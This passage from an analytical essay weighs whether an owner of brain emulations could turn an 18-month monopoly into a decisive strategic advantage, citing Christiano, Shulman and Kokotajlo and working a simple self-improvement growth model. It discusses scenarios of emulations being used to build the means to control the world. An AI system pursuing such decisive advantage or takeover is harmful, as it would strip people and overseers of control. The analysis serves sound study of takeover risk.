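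Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in KatjaGrace's post. New technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely, and a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world, even with better technology. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everybody else, which he thought unlikely. An emulation project would be much larger. One that had spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold improvement to reach the same output. That would still be a lot to achieve in 18 months, but it is less obviously out of reach.

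Even a short monopoly, however, could be long enough for the owner to get permanently ahead. In the government project Shulman describes, the improved emulations would need only days to build what they required to control the rest of the world. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. If an owner's emulations could do that many years of weapons research in 18 months, and its factories could build the resulting weapons, the monopoly would be long enough.

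Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that a leader could win even without a sudden jump in ability. He later added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake, so it deserves little weight. Any such argument also has the difficulty that emulations or AI could speed up spying and copying as well as research, which would shrink the lead in calendar time.

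Whether 18 months is long enough depends mainly on how much of the research the owner's emulations can do at the start. A simple growth model that Bostrom used as an illustration shows why. Let *I* be the emulations' contribution to improving themselves, divided by the contribution of everybody else, including chip makers and academics. Outside work alone would double *I* every 18 months, and the emulations add to that in proportion to their own ability, so that

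d*I*/d*t* = *k* *I* (1 + *I*), with *k* = ln 2 / 18 per month.

After 18 months, a project that started at *I*<sub>0</sub> has reached 2*I*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *I*<sub>0</sub>). A project that starts at 1 per cent of the outside contribution grows 2.02-fold, hardly more than it would have without its emulations' help. One that starts at 50 per cent grows 4-fold. If the emulations contribute as much as everyone else from the first day, they improve a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The formula then goes to infinity, although physical limits would stop the real growth earlier. Even a project with that start would grow only 28 per cent during a 3-month monopoly.

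If the rest of the field were today's size, roughly 500 to 5,000 people, an owner whose cluster could run one emulation at human speed would initially contribute about 0.2 per cent as much as everyone else, or less, and an 18-month monopoly would give it little advantage. An owner who could run 5,000 emulated researchers from the first day would contribute at least as much as everyone else. The field would presumably be larger by the time anyone succeeded, so matching it might take tens of thousands of emulations. An owner could plausibly run that many only if computing power was not the last requirement to be met.
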